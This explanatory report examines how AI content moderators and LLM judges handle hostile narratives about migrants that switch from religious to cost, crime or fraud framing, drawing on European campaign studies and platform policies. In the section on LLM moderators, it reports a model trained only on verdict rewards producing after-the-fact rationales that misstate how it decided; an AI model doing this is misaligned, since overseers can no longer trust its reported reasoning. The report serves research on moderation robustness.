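# How well AI content moderation holds up when hostile narratives change their framing

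## What AI moderation does and what a change of framing is

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules and acting on posts that break them. On large platforms, software does much of this work. The rules usually forbid hate speech. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, for years, finding hate speech often meant checking for particular slurs and insults.

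A hostile narrative is a repeated story that presents a group as deserving blame, exclusion or harm. The people who spread one can keep its conclusion and change its reasons. A group that was first called unwelcome because of its religion is later called unwelcome because it is said to cost too much, commit crimes or cheat the welfare office. A moderation system that caught the first version may miss the later ones. Trying to catch them could also restrict legitimate speech, since plenty of people discuss budgets and crime without wanting anyone driven out.

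### One post, from policy to review

Someone posting in a town's online group might complain about spending on housing and conclude that [group] should be made to leave, without using a slur or making a threat.

Moderation starts from the platform's written policy. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small language model for labelling content, describes such policies as black-and-white codes that leave as little as possible to personal judgement, so that different reviewers reach the same answer on the same post. Specialist teams can weigh unusual circumstances, but they are slow and handle only a tiny fraction of cases. Frontline reviewers and machine learning models handle the rest.

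Next a model scores the post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one system that predicts whether a post is hate speech and another that decides whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. Suppose the platform removes posts that score at least 0.9 out of 1 and sends those between 0.7 and 0.9 to reviewers. The housing post scores 0.62, so it stays up and no reviewer sees it. A cruder post with the same conclusion might score 0.97 and be removed immediately. These numbers are invented, but a real system can fail this way.

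Platforms also use matching. Meta's technology, for example, acts on new posts that are identical or nearly identical to posts already found to break the rules. This works well on a meme that thousands of people repost. It helps little when a narrative is reframed, because a reframed post reaches the same conclusion as the earlier ones with hardly any of the same wording.

A neighbour might report the post. According to Meta, software handles some of these reports too. Meta ranks the queue for human review so that the potentially most harmful content comes first, and a calm complaint about housing budgets probably ranks low. If the post reaches a reviewer, they apply the same black-and-white policy, and the model then trains on their decision. If they leave the post up, the model becomes slightly more likely to leave up the next one.

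Human reviewers see fewer posts than they used to. Meta's *How review teams work*, updated in November 2024, still described thousands of reviewers handling cases that technology missed or could not settle. According to Financial Times reporting relayed in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), large language models (LLMs) had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review by mid-2026, and the company planned for them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reserves policy writing, model testing and the highest-stakes decisions for people.

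How well the new arrangement works is in dispute. In Meta's own tests, the LLM systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the same systems miss nuance and take down posts they shouldn't. Both could be true, since Meta's figures are averages. The results by policy area that Meta published in March 2026 cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but not hate speech. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has flagged a weakness closer to the housing post. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists coded language, along with sarcasm and humour, among the things LLMs struggle with.

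### Classifiers, LLM moderators and LLM judges

The model that scored the housing post could be one of two kinds. One is a moderation classifier, which engineers train on labelled posts to score new posts for hate or toxicity. The classifier never receives the policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier has to infer the rule from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the rest. If nearly all the hateful examples attacked religion, the inferred rule may rely on religious vocabulary because those examples share it.

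An LLM moderator is a large language model that is given a policy and decides whether a post breaks it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes how the written rules become part of the model's instructions, so staff can change the system's behaviour by editing text, without a new round of labelling and training. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a version they studied at Meta, whose input combines a task instruction, the policy and the content. The model outputs a written chain of reasoning, a verdict (violation or not) and a probability for that verdict.

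In principle, this suits reframed hostility, because a policy can forbid calls to expel a group on any ground, and an LLM can apply that rule to a ground that none of its training examples contained. However, companies often train their LLM moderators on labelled posts as well. Liu and colleagues did so, sometimes with only a few hundred examples, and the choice of examples can then bias the model much as it biases a classifier. The written reasoning is also weaker evidence of how the model reached its verdict than it appears. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to under 50, and it increasingly produced rationales after the fact to fit the expected answer.

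Running an LLM on every post is slow and expensive, so platforms tend to use it only for unclear cases, as Kath and colleagues describe. OpenAI does something similar in domains such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers select relevant content for a reasoning model to examine. It adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than the reasoning model. In this layered design, if the fast classifier doesn't flag the housing post, the LLM that might have followed its argument never receives it.

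An LLM judge has a different job from a moderator. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes it as a powerful LLM with judging instructions that evaluates the output of other LLMs; researchers also use such judges to label test items. One model can fill both roles, and Liu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade the reasoning of their own moderator. A moderator's error wrongly keeps or removes one post, while a judge's error gives a wrong score to every system that researchers measure against its labels. A judge's errors can also go mostly in one direction. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge relabelled an existing hate speech test set and called 748 items hateful that the original labels marked as not hateful. It made the opposite error on 270 items.

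### Thresholds and errors

Four terms describe how a system performs.

- The threshold is the score at or above which the system flags a post.
- Recall is the share of violating posts that the system flags.
- The miss rate is the share of violating posts that it fails to flag, so recall and miss rate add up to 100%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of permitted posts that it wrongly flags.

Suppose 100 posts out of 1,000 break the policy. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags 80 of those 100, along with 90 of the 900 permitted posts. Its recall is 80%, its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 10%. More than half of the posts it flags are permitted. If the threshold is raised to 0.8, the classifier flags 50 violating posts and 18 permitted ones, so the false alarm rate falls to 2% but the miss rate rises to 50%.

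Any removal threshold trades missed violations against wrongful removals, and companies choose where to set it. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes him as saying "We're going to catch less bad stuff", but that fewer innocent people would lose posts and accounts. The violating posts that stay up because of a higher threshold are mostly those with middling scores. Reframed posts are likely to be among them if a classifier relies on openly abusive wording.

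LLM moderators also have thresholds, but moving them can have less effect. Liu and colleagues found that a reasoning model has usually reached an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the probability it then outputs is close to 0 or 1 and few posts fall in between. One of their remedies was to run the model several times on the same post and combine the results.

A single recall figure can also hide a system's failure to catch reframed posts. Suppose 80 of the 100 violating posts are crude and 20 are reframed. A system that catches 78 of the crude posts and 2 of the reframed ones still has a recall of 80%.

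### Frame, standpoint and substitution

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a post emphasises, such as cost, crime, fraud or culture, and it determines what the problem seems to be. The idea comes from political communication. *Modeling Framing in Immigration Discourse on Social Media* (Mendelsohn, Budak and Jurgens, 2021) uses Robert Entman's account, in which framing defines a problem, diagnoses its cause, makes a judgement and suggests a solution. A standpoint is the conclusion that a post leads its reader to, whether stated or implied.

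Either can easily appear without the other. A post about what newcomers cost the town can end with a call for a bigger budget. Mendelsohn and colleagues point to tweets that express a wish to drive immigrants out but give no reason. A reader might guess that the reason is crime, but that isn't in the text. Even trained people find frames hard to identify. On the tweets that two annotators labelled, agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

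Frame substitution means keeping the hostile conclusion about a group while changing the frame that supports it. For example, four posts can argue that "[group] should be made to leave" on four different grounds. Each ground roughly matches one of the ways of portraying immigrants as a threat that Mendelsohn and colleagues catalogued.

| Frame | Ground for "[group] should be made to leave" | Nearest category in Mendelsohn and colleagues |
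|---|---|---|
| Culture | their customs do not fit the town's | threat to national cohesion |
| Cost | they use up money meant for residents | fiscal threat |
| Crime | they make the streets unsafe | threat to public order |
| Fraud | they obtained their benefits by lying | split between fiscal threat and public order |

The rows differ in vocabulary and in the evidence that would support or undermine the claim. Police statistics, for example, have no bearing on whether customs fit. Each row is also close to a different ordinary debate, about integration, welfare budgets or policing, in which most posts are permissible. The target and the standpoint stay the same in every row. A paraphrase, by contrast, changes the words but keeps the reason given for the claim, and a coded term replaces only the name of the group.

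Substitution affects moderation software in the same way whether or not the campaign means to evade it. A campaign may switch to arguments about cost simply because a budget crisis is in the news, or because an older accusation no longer persuades anyone.

### Two ways an identity cue can be absent

Writers on this subject sometimes say that a hostile post lacks identity cues. The phrase covers two unrelated situations.

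In one situation, the targets lack an identity marker, a trait such as religion or skin colour that a campaign can attack. For example, Ukrainian refugees in a mostly Christian country broadly share their hosts' religion, but a post against them may still name them in every line. In the other, the post lacks a group term, a word that names the targeted group. A post about "the new arrivals" names no group, although its readers may well have in mind people of a different religion from their own.

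The missing marker is a fact about the campaign and the people it targets, and establishing it takes knowledge of the refugees and their hosts that the text of a post may not supply. It matters because it narrows the choice of frames. A campaign that can't attack refugees over religion is more likely to turn to cost or fraud.

Classifiers work on text, so a missing group term can affect their predictions. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they frequently relied on group terms to predict hate, and that all five let through too much hate that used coded messages instead. A system that relies on group terms loses one of its main signals when "[group]" becomes "the new arrivals", even if the frame and the standpoint stay the same.

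A post can lack one of these without lacking the other. The post about Ukrainians has a group term, but a classifier may still miss it because complaints about fraud were rare in the training data. The post about new arrivals has no group term, but it may attack the newcomers' religion at length. Good recall on posts about Ukrainian refugees would therefore not show how well a classifier catches posts that name no group, and a test that changed both the target and the group term could not separate the effects of the two changes.

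Context can sometimes supply the missing name. The sample prompt in Liu and colleagues has slots for the account's name, biography, stated country and recent posts, and last week's posts may show who the new arrivals are. But a model can also infer a target that isn't there. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared LLM labels with an expert's on TikTok material about immigrants. In one pattern of disagreement, the LLMs found implicit references too readily in terse items. People also have trouble with this. In the study's pilot, annotators all agreed on only 30% of the items that the majority called anti-immigrant, compared with 63% of the others.

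### Explicit, implicit and soft hate

Frames describe the grounds of a hostile post, which are separate from its manner. A complaint about crime, for example, can come with or without slurs. Explicit hate uses slurs, threats or openly abusive language. Implicit hate is hostility to a protected group without slurs or open threats, expressed through stereotype, irony or metaphor. Hartmann and colleagues sometimes add that implicit hate lacks identity terms, the words that name the group. It is better to leave that condition out of the definition, since a sarcastic remark can name its target.

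Soft hate is hostility expressed through reasonable-sounding arguments from shared values, without openly abusive wording. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026), a test set of such posts, breaks the argument into parts. The post states a value that nearly everyone holds, such as safety, and makes a claim about the targeted group. The reader infers that the group does harm, that harm calls for sanctions, and that the group should therefore go. The housing post at the start differs only in stating its conclusion outright.

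By the broad definition, soft hate is one kind of implicit hate. Su and colleagues instead group explicit and implicit hate together as "hard" hate, because they consider both to cross a legal or policy line, and describe soft hate as superficially compliant with policy. This distinction affects how to interpret a miss rate, which counts only posts that break the rules. A moderator that leaves up a soft-hate post has made an error only if the platform's policy forbids that post.

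## How hostile campaigns change their framing

Past campaigns are the best guide to which changes of frame a moderation test should include. The most closely studied recent case is hostility to Ukrainian refugees after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Radical right parties in Europe had spent years attacking refugees from the Middle East and Africa over their religion, ethnicity and skin colour. Much of this rhetoric did not fit Ukrainians, who mostly shared those traits with their hosts.

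The parties then did something like swapping religion for money, but campaigns can change their framing in at least three ways. In replacement, a campaign drops one frame and takes up another. In reweighting, it keeps its existing frames but gives some of them more room. A campaign that can't use its targets' religion can also build a new identity threat, by finding or inventing something else about who they are that supposedly makes them dangerous.

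These patterns challenge moderation software in different ways. Replacement may introduce arguments that are absent from a classifier's training data. Reweighting reuses old arguments, but the training data may contain them mostly in posts about a different group. A new identity threat has its own vocabulary, such as the names of wartime leaders, and a reader may need to know some local history to recognise the accusation.

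### From "culturally close" to welfare abuse

A discourse analysis published in 2025 examined posts by five opposition parties: Alternative for Germany (AfD), Poland's Confederation, Bulgaria's Revival, and two Czech parties, Freedom and Direct Democracy (SPD) and Trikolora. The researcher searched the Facebook, X and Telegram accounts of the parties and their elected officials for words such as "refugees", "migrants" and "Ukrainians", and found 459 posts about Ukrainian refugees from the first thirteen months of the war (24 February 2022 to 31 March 2023).

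The researcher and an assistant coded the posts for seven frames. Four concern whether the refugees deserve refuge: how close they are to the host nation in culture and religion, why they fled, whether they are women and children or men, and whether it would be better to help them nearer home. The other three present a threat. One covers internal stability, including crime, loss of national identity and population replacement, and another covers pressure on benefits and other limited resources. The third is fascism, the only frame that came from the posts themselves, because earlier research had not linked it to hostility to refugees. A post could receive several codes.

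In the first weeks most of the parties welcomed Ukrainians, or at least preferred them to other refugees. AfD politicians called them culturally close and easier to integrate, and Trikolora recalled that Czechs and Ukrainians had once shared a state. The AfD and Confederation also used the welcome to attack people from the Middle East and North Africa, whom they contrasted with Ukrainians and described as illegal economic migrants. Around a fifth of the AfD's posts between mid-March and the end of April 2022 cited a news report that two men from Nigeria and Tunisia, carrying Ukrainian passports, had allegedly raped a Ukrainian woman in refugee accommodation. The party used the report to argue for admitting only Ukrainian women and children. Only Revival avoided comparing Ukrainians with other refugees.

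The preference did not last. Politicians first questioned whether Ukrainians needed to come so far, arguing that Poland was safe and the fighting was confined to certain regions. They accused refugees of petty crimes such as leaving restaurant bills unpaid and stealing duvets. They also described refugees as rich and ungrateful, driving expensive cars and collecting benefits while local pensioners sat in cold homes.

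In the monthly figures, posts about whether Ukrainians deserved refuge clustered in the early months. But posts about crime, violence and fascism peaked in March 2022, when the welcome was still going on, and then faded, so hostility didn't simply follow welcome. Posts about economic and social burdens were common throughout the period, which suggests that the balance between frames shifted more than new frames replaced old ones.

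The parties' emphases also differed by country.

| Country | Parties | Posts | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | AfD | 235 | luxury and benefits; alleged discrimination against ethnic Germans from Russia; Roma from Ukraine |
| Poland | Confederation | 115 | "Ukrainization" and population replacement; wartime massacres of Poles |
| Czechia | SPD and Trikolora | 64 | citizens treated worse than foreigners; Roma from Ukraine as welfare fraudsters |
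| Bulgaria | Revival | 45 | fascism; damage to Soviet monuments; refugees as holidaymakers |

More than half the posts come from the AfD, so any figure for the whole sample mostly describes Germany. Revival's 45 posts average three or four a month, so a single post can change a frame's share of the party's monthly posts by a quarter or more. The sample is good evidence that these frames exist, but much weaker evidence of how common each one was in Bulgaria in a particular month, such as October 2022.

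Some of the differences have local causes. Bulgaria housed Ukrainians in resort hotels but had put Syrians and Afghans in trailers and asylum centres, so Revival could base its story about holidaymakers on a real decision. Household bills were rising in all four countries, so complaints about benefits had an audience whatever the refugees' religion.

A party that says "take them in" about Ukrainians in March and "they should go home" in October has changed its standpoint as well as its frame, so strictly speaking this is not frame substitution. The parties' conduct counts as substitution only if the target group is refugees in general, because the parties have been hostile to refugees since at least 2015 and their grounds changed when a different group arrived. An early post praising Ukrainians and a later one attacking them make a poor pair for testing a classifier, because one that scores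 them differently may be correctly responding to the change of conclusion.

The cost frame wasn't new to these parties either. *Our people first again* notes that the Czech SPD already wanted to exclude immigrants and Roma from social security. It describes how the party's leader, Tomio Okamura, moved from hesitant criticism of the invasion to welfare chauvinism, the view that benefits belong to natives. According to Review of Democracy's *From Victims to Workers* (2025), Okamura accused displaced Ukrainians of abusing welfare and claimed most were economic refugees. The Czech government answered with figures on how many Ukrainians had jobs, and said they contributed more than the state spent on humanitarian aid for them. Over time, the dominant picture of Ukrainians in Czechia changed from vulnerable victims to productive workers.

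The accusation and the government's reply were both framed around what Ukrainians cost, and they would share words such as "benefits", "contributions" and "jobs". The German coalition's proposal to cut benefits for some later arrivals from Ukraine belongs to the same frame. Vocabulary clearly can't determine whether a post in this frame breaks a platform's rules.

### The same accusations against different groups

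The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which coordinates a network of fact-checkers, compared false stories about Ukrainians with false stories about migrants from the Global South in *Disinformers use similar arguments and techniques to steer hate against migrants*. It drew on articles by nearly two dozen fact-checking organisations in more than twenty European countries, mostly from 2023 onwards. Both groups were mainly accused of being violent or criminal and of living at their hosts' expense. If campaigners turn to cost and crime because they can't use religion, those accusations ought to be less common against groups whose religion they can attack.

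The techniques also matched. After thousands of people reached the Italian island of Lampedusa in September 2023, social media users shared an old video of people attacking police and claimed the attackers had just landed there. Others shared a video of a street brawl and claimed it showed Ukrainians beating Poles for refusing to repeat a Ukrainian salute. Warsaw authorities said no Ukrainians had taken part, but fact-checkers found the story in ten countries, from Finland to Spain.

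The fact-checkers, however, found fewer false stories about Ukrainian violence, and the stories about money were a little more restrained because Ukrainians were fleeing an invasion. But EDMO judged the accusation that the refugees were really men avoiding their duty to be even stronger against Ukrainians. Claims spread in Poland, Ireland, France and Italy that most displaced Ukrainians were men and that Ukraine wanted them back for the front.

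The most useful difference for a tester is whether the cost stories also involve religion. In Spain, people falsely claimed that the government paid special aid to women who wear a veil. In Germany, people have shared a story since 2017 about a Syrian man with four wives and 23 children who receives an allowance of 30,000 euros a month. Both are complaints about religion as well as money. The equivalent stories about Ukrainians, that they qualify for a pension after one day or can withdraw unlimited cash, don't involve religion. A classifier that learned to rely on mentions of the veil and the wives might miss the stories about Ukrainians, even if its training data contained plenty of posts about cost.

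Hostility to Roma from Ukraine allows a comparison within a single refugee population. Roma have long faced hostility in Central Europe as an ethnic minority, so campaigners had an identity marker to attack. In the 459 party posts, Czech and German politicians combined attacks on Roma identity with accusations of fraud. They singled out Roma families as the welfare fraudsters among the refugees, argued that some were not real war refugees because they spoke only Romani or held Hungarian passports, and described their way of life as incompatible with the host society. The AfD also combined the two against African students who had fled Ukraine, when one of its regional leaders suggested that they had conjured up their Ukrainian passports.

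Politicians had also accused Ukrainians of burdening the state and committing crimes before there were any war refugees. Andits (2026), in *Alcoholic Mobsters and Welfare Criminals*, examined two widely circulated Facebook posts from Hungary's 2018 election campaign by Ferenc Gyurcsány, a former prime minister then in opposition. The posts portrayed Ukrainians as welfare abusers and criminal outsiders. After 2022 Gyurcsány took a pro-Ukrainian position. The posts show that the story did not depend on the war and was not confined to the radical right, although two posts by one politician can't show how widespread it was.

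EDMO's comparison can't show how often campaigners use each frame, because fact-checkers pick claims that are false, checkable and usually already popular. They may find nothing to check in a post that says [group] should leave because the town can't afford them, and they would have no reason to write about a post that uses accurate budget figures to reach the same conclusion. Both kinds of post could appear constantly on a platform and still be missing from the collection. The comparison does show that cost and crime are standard accusations against very different groups, so a test that used them only against targets without an identity marker would be unrealistic.

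### "Ukrainization" and other new identity threats

Campaigns against Ukrainians could make little use of religion or skin colour, but they still appealed to identity. In February 2022 the Confederation launched a campaign called "Stop the Ukrainization of Poland", which presented refugees as a threat to the country's ethnic make-up and culture. Its politicians warned of a powerful new minority and of Ukrainian enclaves in Polish cities. The idea resembles the older claim that Muslims were "Islamizing" Europe. Polish far-right groups had already been using the slogan against Ukrainian workers and students since 2018.

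The other material came from history. During the Second World War, the Ukrainian Insurgent Army killed large numbers of Poles in Volhynia and Eastern Galicia, and Poland recognised the killings as genocide in 2016. A Confederation politician argued that hatred of Poles had been part of Ukrainian culture for centuries and that the new arrivals were unlikely to have shed it. The Polish Geremek Foundation (2023) describes a stereotype of the Ukrainian as an extreme nationalist who hates Poles. It also found accounts, some of them bots in a network that repeated Russian propaganda, publishing dozens or even hundreds of posts a day to push a "Ukrainization" hashtag. In Bulgaria, which has a different history with Ukraine, Revival invoked a Waffen-SS division made up mainly of Ukrainian volunteers.

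EDMO noticed the same pattern across its collection. It explained that because religion doesn't set Ukrainians apart from many Europeans, some of the false stories instead portrayed them as ultra-nationalists with anti-democratic values. This is the clearest statement in these sources that the lack of a religious difference led to a new accusation, which was also about identity.

These identity threats were more prominent in some countries than in others. Debunk.org's *Anti-refugee propagandists target economic concerns and fears of cultural "Ukrainization"* compiles twelve weekly reports on disinformation in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, from 27 June to 18 September 2022. In Latvia and Lithuania, the most consistent message was that governments put refugees before their own citizens. Cultural and political themes were stronger in Estonia and Poland, although "Ukrainization" appeared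 in all four countries. A Latvian Facebook post, for instance, complained that Ukrainian flags were erasing Latvian culture. In Estonia, some content conflated Ukrainian refugees with Russians living abroad, so that resentment of Russians carried over to the refugees.

The leading story depends on the measure. The story that refugees were spoiled and ungrateful drew the most interactions, but one Polish TikTok video accounted for about two-thirds of them. The story that refugees threatened the host country's stability appeared in the most separate articles, posts and videos, most of which were aimed at Estonia. The stability category covers claims about culture as well as claims that refugees carry HIV and tuberculosis, so it doesn't correspond to a single frame. The data contain no relevant content for four of the twelve weeks in Latvia and six in Lithuania. They also exclude material aimed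 at Russian speakers in the Baltic states, who Debunk.org says are the target of most disinformation there.

Debunk.org suggests that propagandists in Latvia may have returned to generic complaints they had perfected in earlier refugee crises, after specifically anti-Ukrainian stories proved less effective. If so, they tried the identity threat first and then fell back on the cost frame, the reverse of the order usually assumed. Debunk.org offers this only as one interpretation, and twelve weeks of data can't confirm it.

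By the 2023 election campaign, the Confederation was using both kinds of frame at once. FREE Network's *Migration Shocks and Voting* (2026) reports that the party made opposition to Ukrainian refugees a central theme, combining the slogan "Poland only for Poles" with attacks on government spending on refugee aid. The campaign may have backfired where people knew the refugees. For each additional percentage point of Ukrainian refugees in the local population, the far-right vote share was 1.1 to 1.9 points lower. But a working paper from October 2025 linked the arrival of refugees in Poland to higher far-right support, particularly in rural and low-wage counties and near the Ukrainian border. The effect on votes therefore remains disputed, and the popularity of a frame among campaigners doesn't prove that it persuades voters.

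### Overcrowding at the Swiss border

Most of the evidence so far consists of campaigners' posts, which can't show whether the grounds they gave were true. *The Free Movement of People and the Success of Far-Right Parties* (Alrababah, Beerli and colleagues, 2024) measured several of the harms usually cited against immigration, after Switzerland opened its labour market to EU citizens. Restrictions began to loosen in 2000, and from mid-2004 cross-border workers had full access to jobs in the border region. Most of the growth in the foreign population came from neighbouring countries, and these newcomers spoke the same language as the locals and often shared their religion and ethnicity.

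The study compares 523 municipalities within a 15-minute drive of a border crossing with 470 that lie 15 to 30 minutes away. Its method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the first group and subtracts the change in the second:

effect = (border after − border before) − (further away after − further away before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national scandal or a recession. What remains is the effect of opening the border, if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths. This assumption can't be proved, but their paths were similar before the reform.

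The number of immigrant workers in the border municipalities rose by 14% relative to the comparison group. Support for anti-immigrant parties rose by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 10. This is a large effect, about a third of their earlier support, although the interval also allows for a fairly small one. Further from the border, these parties' share of the vote rose from about 25% to about 30%, while in the border municipalities it started lower and caught up.

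Alrababah and colleagues then tested the usual explanations. Earnings surveys covering between a sixth and a half of all employment showed no significant harm to Swiss workers' jobs or wages, and wages near the border may have risen slightly. People there did not become more worried about unemployment or housing costs. They were also not significantly more likely to want to protect Swiss traditions or to emphasise law and order. The researchers call these last results only suggestive, because the surveys questioned different people each time.

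The Swiss People's Party changed its campaign by taking up the term "density stress", which biologists had used for the effects of overcrowding on animals. It applied the term to full trains, congested roads, lost farmland and queues at the cinema, blamed the crowding on foreigners and proposed to limit immigration. With this frame, a politician can oppose immigrants without mentioning their religion or ethnicity, or making any openly xenophobic claim. Traffic counters, the best available measure of crowding, showed that roads became busier between 1997 and 2015, but the increase was no greater near the border than further away.

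"Density stress" in Switzerland is probably the best documented case of a new frame used against people with few identity markers, though it was new mainly in its wording. Since the 1970s Swiss campaigners had complained of both "over-foreignization", meaning threats to culture and safety, and "overpopulation", meaning too many people. Campaigners revived the second complaint under the more scientific-sounding name. The older frames stayed in use. News coverage that mentioned anti-immigrant parties together with overcrowding rose from the late 2000s and peaked in the mid-2010s, but coverage of economic threats continued, and Alrababah and colleagues conclude that the parties probably added to their traditional stories rather than abandoning them. During the same years the parties also played on fears of Islam, and in 2009 Swiss voters banned the building of minarets.

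It is less certain that the overcrowding story won votes. In the canton of Ticino, politicians from border municipalities, mostly on the far right, began to sponsor a larger share of immigration-related bills than those from further away, by just over one percentage point. Opposition to equal opportunities for foreigners grew most among people with a middling interest in politics. One theory of persuasion predicts this, because such people hear political messages but have less settled views with which to resist them. However, the differences between the groups of voters were not statistically significant. Opening the border clearly raised the anti-immigrant vote in this study. The new frame is a plausible explanation, but the study did not measure its effect.

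### Does a missing identity marker cause the change?

The claim that campaigns substitute frames when identity markers are missing is well supported in its weaker version, which is that campaigners give up attacks that plainly don't fit. The parties in the 2025 analysis did not attack Ukrainians as religious outsiders, and several did the opposite. In Switzerland, parties used fear of Islam and complaints about crowding in the same years, and aimed the complaints about crowding at neighbours for whom fear of Islam would have made no sense.

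The evidence is poor for the stronger claim that campaigners turn to cost, crime or fraud because their target lacks the usual markers. Before 2022, politicians were already complaining about the cost of Roma and other immigrants, and in Hungary about the cost of Ukrainians themselves. EDMO found cost and crime stories about targets both with and without the usual markers. In Poland and Estonia, campaigners who lacked those markers put much of their effort into new cultural and historical ones.

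Other factors could also explain why cost was so prominent in 2022. Energy and food prices were rising. Governments were announcing benefits for refugees, which gave opponents something specific to attack. Several of the parties were friendly to Russia, and complaining about the cost of refugees let them undermine support for Ukraine without defending the invasion. Some people who spread such stories simply want money from website traffic or sales. IFES's *Risks to Community Cohesion between Ukrainian Refugees and Host Communities* lists this motive. Any of these factors could have made cost prominent even if Ukrainians had been Muslim.

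A better test would apply one coding scheme to the same politicians' posts over the same months about two groups, one with a marker they usually attack and one without. If the missing marker matters, a larger share of the posts about the group without it should focus on cost, even after allowing for prices and policy. None of these studies does this. The 2025 analysis coded only posts that referred to Ukrainian refugees, and EDMO compared the two groups but gave no counts.

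For now, people designing moderation tests should not assume that each kind of target has its own kind of frame. Their tests should include posts about cost, crime and fraud that target groups with and without the usual markers. They should also include posts that combine one of those frames with an identity attack, as in the stories about Roma, and posts that present a new identity threat, such as "Ukrainization".

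### What the samples leave out

Larger samples would not necessarily show more clearly which frames are common, because the results also depend on how researchers find the posts. Social Media Lab's *Digital battleground* summarises a study by Anatoliy Gruzd, Philip Mai and Omar Taleb, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They collected 811,933 Twitter posts in ten European languages from the first year of the war, all mentioning Ukraine together with refugees, immigrants or asylum seekers. From these they identified 2,045 toxic posts that probably expressed hostility to refugees, and coded them by hand.

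A third of the coded posts were mainly partisan, attacking or defending political camps. Another 20% opposed anti-refugee stories, even though the set was selected for probable hostility. Because the researchers started from toxic language, the set probably also misses many calm arguments that a town can't afford [group], which are the reframed posts of most interest here. The study also found that 53% of the coded posts matched pro-Kremlin narratives against Ukraine. That figure describes only what the posts argued, since an ordinary user who has never seen Russian propaganda can make the same argument.

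The choice of search terms can even determine which frame seems to dominate. One group of researchers collected 16,700 tweets from January and February 2023 using words and hashtags linked to anti-Ukrainian stories. Most of the tweets alleged that displays of Ukrainian nationality were taking over Polish culture. Another group collected 55,035 Polish posts from 2022 that contained the neutral phrases "Ukrainians" and "in Poland". The dominant frames in those posts included conflict, international relations and assistance to Ukrainians, and 60% of the posts were negative. A search for hostile hashtags will naturally find many posts about the subjects of those hashtags, though opinion may also have changed between the two periods, and the researchers categorized the posts differently.

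The 2025 analysis, the *First Monday* study and the collection of 55,035 posts also relied on group terms such as "refugees" or "Ukrainians" in their searches. A post that complained only about "the new arrivals" would not have matched any of the three searches, so these samples can't be used to estimate how often campaigners leave out the group's name.

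## Deciding which reframed posts break the rules

Any miss rate for reframed posts depends on which of them the platform's policy forbids. Suppose researchers collect 100 reframed posts, count them all as violations and find that a system flags 50. They would calculate a miss rate of 50%. But if the policy permits 40 of the posts, and the system correctly flagged none of those, it missed 10 of 60 violations, or about 17%. This mistake is easy to make because a hostile post doesn't necessarily break the rules. Facebook, for instance, prohibits calling people of a particular nationality fraudsters but allows users to say the same of refugees.

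### The parts of a hate policy

Hate policies usually have four parts. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as ethnicity, religion or disability, that users may not attack people for. The target is whoever the post attacks, and the policy normally applies only if the post singles them out by a protected characteristic. The prohibited attack is what the post does to the target, such as comparing them to animals or demanding their exclusion. Exceptions allow some posts that would otherwise break the policy, such as a news report that quotes a slur.

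This list includes neither the frame nor the standpoint, so a post can be plainly hostile and still contain none of the attacks that a policy forbids. The frame matters when it changes the attack, since accusations of murder and benefit fraud may come under different rules. The standpoint matters when it is itself a prohibited attack, as a call to expel a group often is.

How a moderator applies the rules also depends on whether the identity cue is missing from the targeted group or only from the post's wording. Ukrainian refugees lack the identity marker that Europe's radical right had usually attacked, but a policy that covers national origin still protects them as Ukrainians. If a post mentions only "the new arrivals", a moderator first has to work out whether the phrase stands for a protected group. Under its *Hateful conduct* policy, Meta sometimes treats a word or phrase as a proxy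 for a protected characteristic, depending on local usage.

### Meta's and YouTube's rules on migrants

As of 25 October 2026, Meta's policy forbids direct attacks on people, rather than ideas or institutions, based on characteristics such as race, national origin, religion and disability. Immigration status gets weaker protection. Meta says it will "protect refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers from the most severe attacks", which it calls Tier 1, and it allows criticism of immigration policy.

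Tier 1 includes comparing people to animals or germs, calling them sexual predators or violent criminals, hoping that they die or fall ill, and using slurs. It does not apply if the post attacks less than half of a group. Tier 2 covers lesser attacks, including insults about a group's character, such as allegations of dishonesty or "basic criminality". It also covers calls to exclude people from a place, political rights, jobs and economic entitlements, or social services. But Tier 2 protects people only on the basis of a full protected characteristic, and immigration status isn't one.

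On 7 January 2025, Meta moved accusations of lesser crimes from Tier 1 to Tier 2. The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) points out that Meta now allows users to assert that most migrants are thieves. A researcher who reuses labels from 2024 would therefore count some permitted posts as violations.

YouTube gives migrants broader protection. Its *Hate speech policy*, as it stood on 25 July 2026, lists immigration status alongside race, religion and nationality, and does not put it in a lower tier. The policy forbids content whose purpose is to incite hatred against a protected group, stereotypes that promote hatred, including those presented as fact, and conspiratorial claims that a group is corrupt or malicious. YouTube may make exceptions for material in the public interest, such as campaign speeches and debates over what a government is doing,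 but it says this is "not a pass to promote hate speech".

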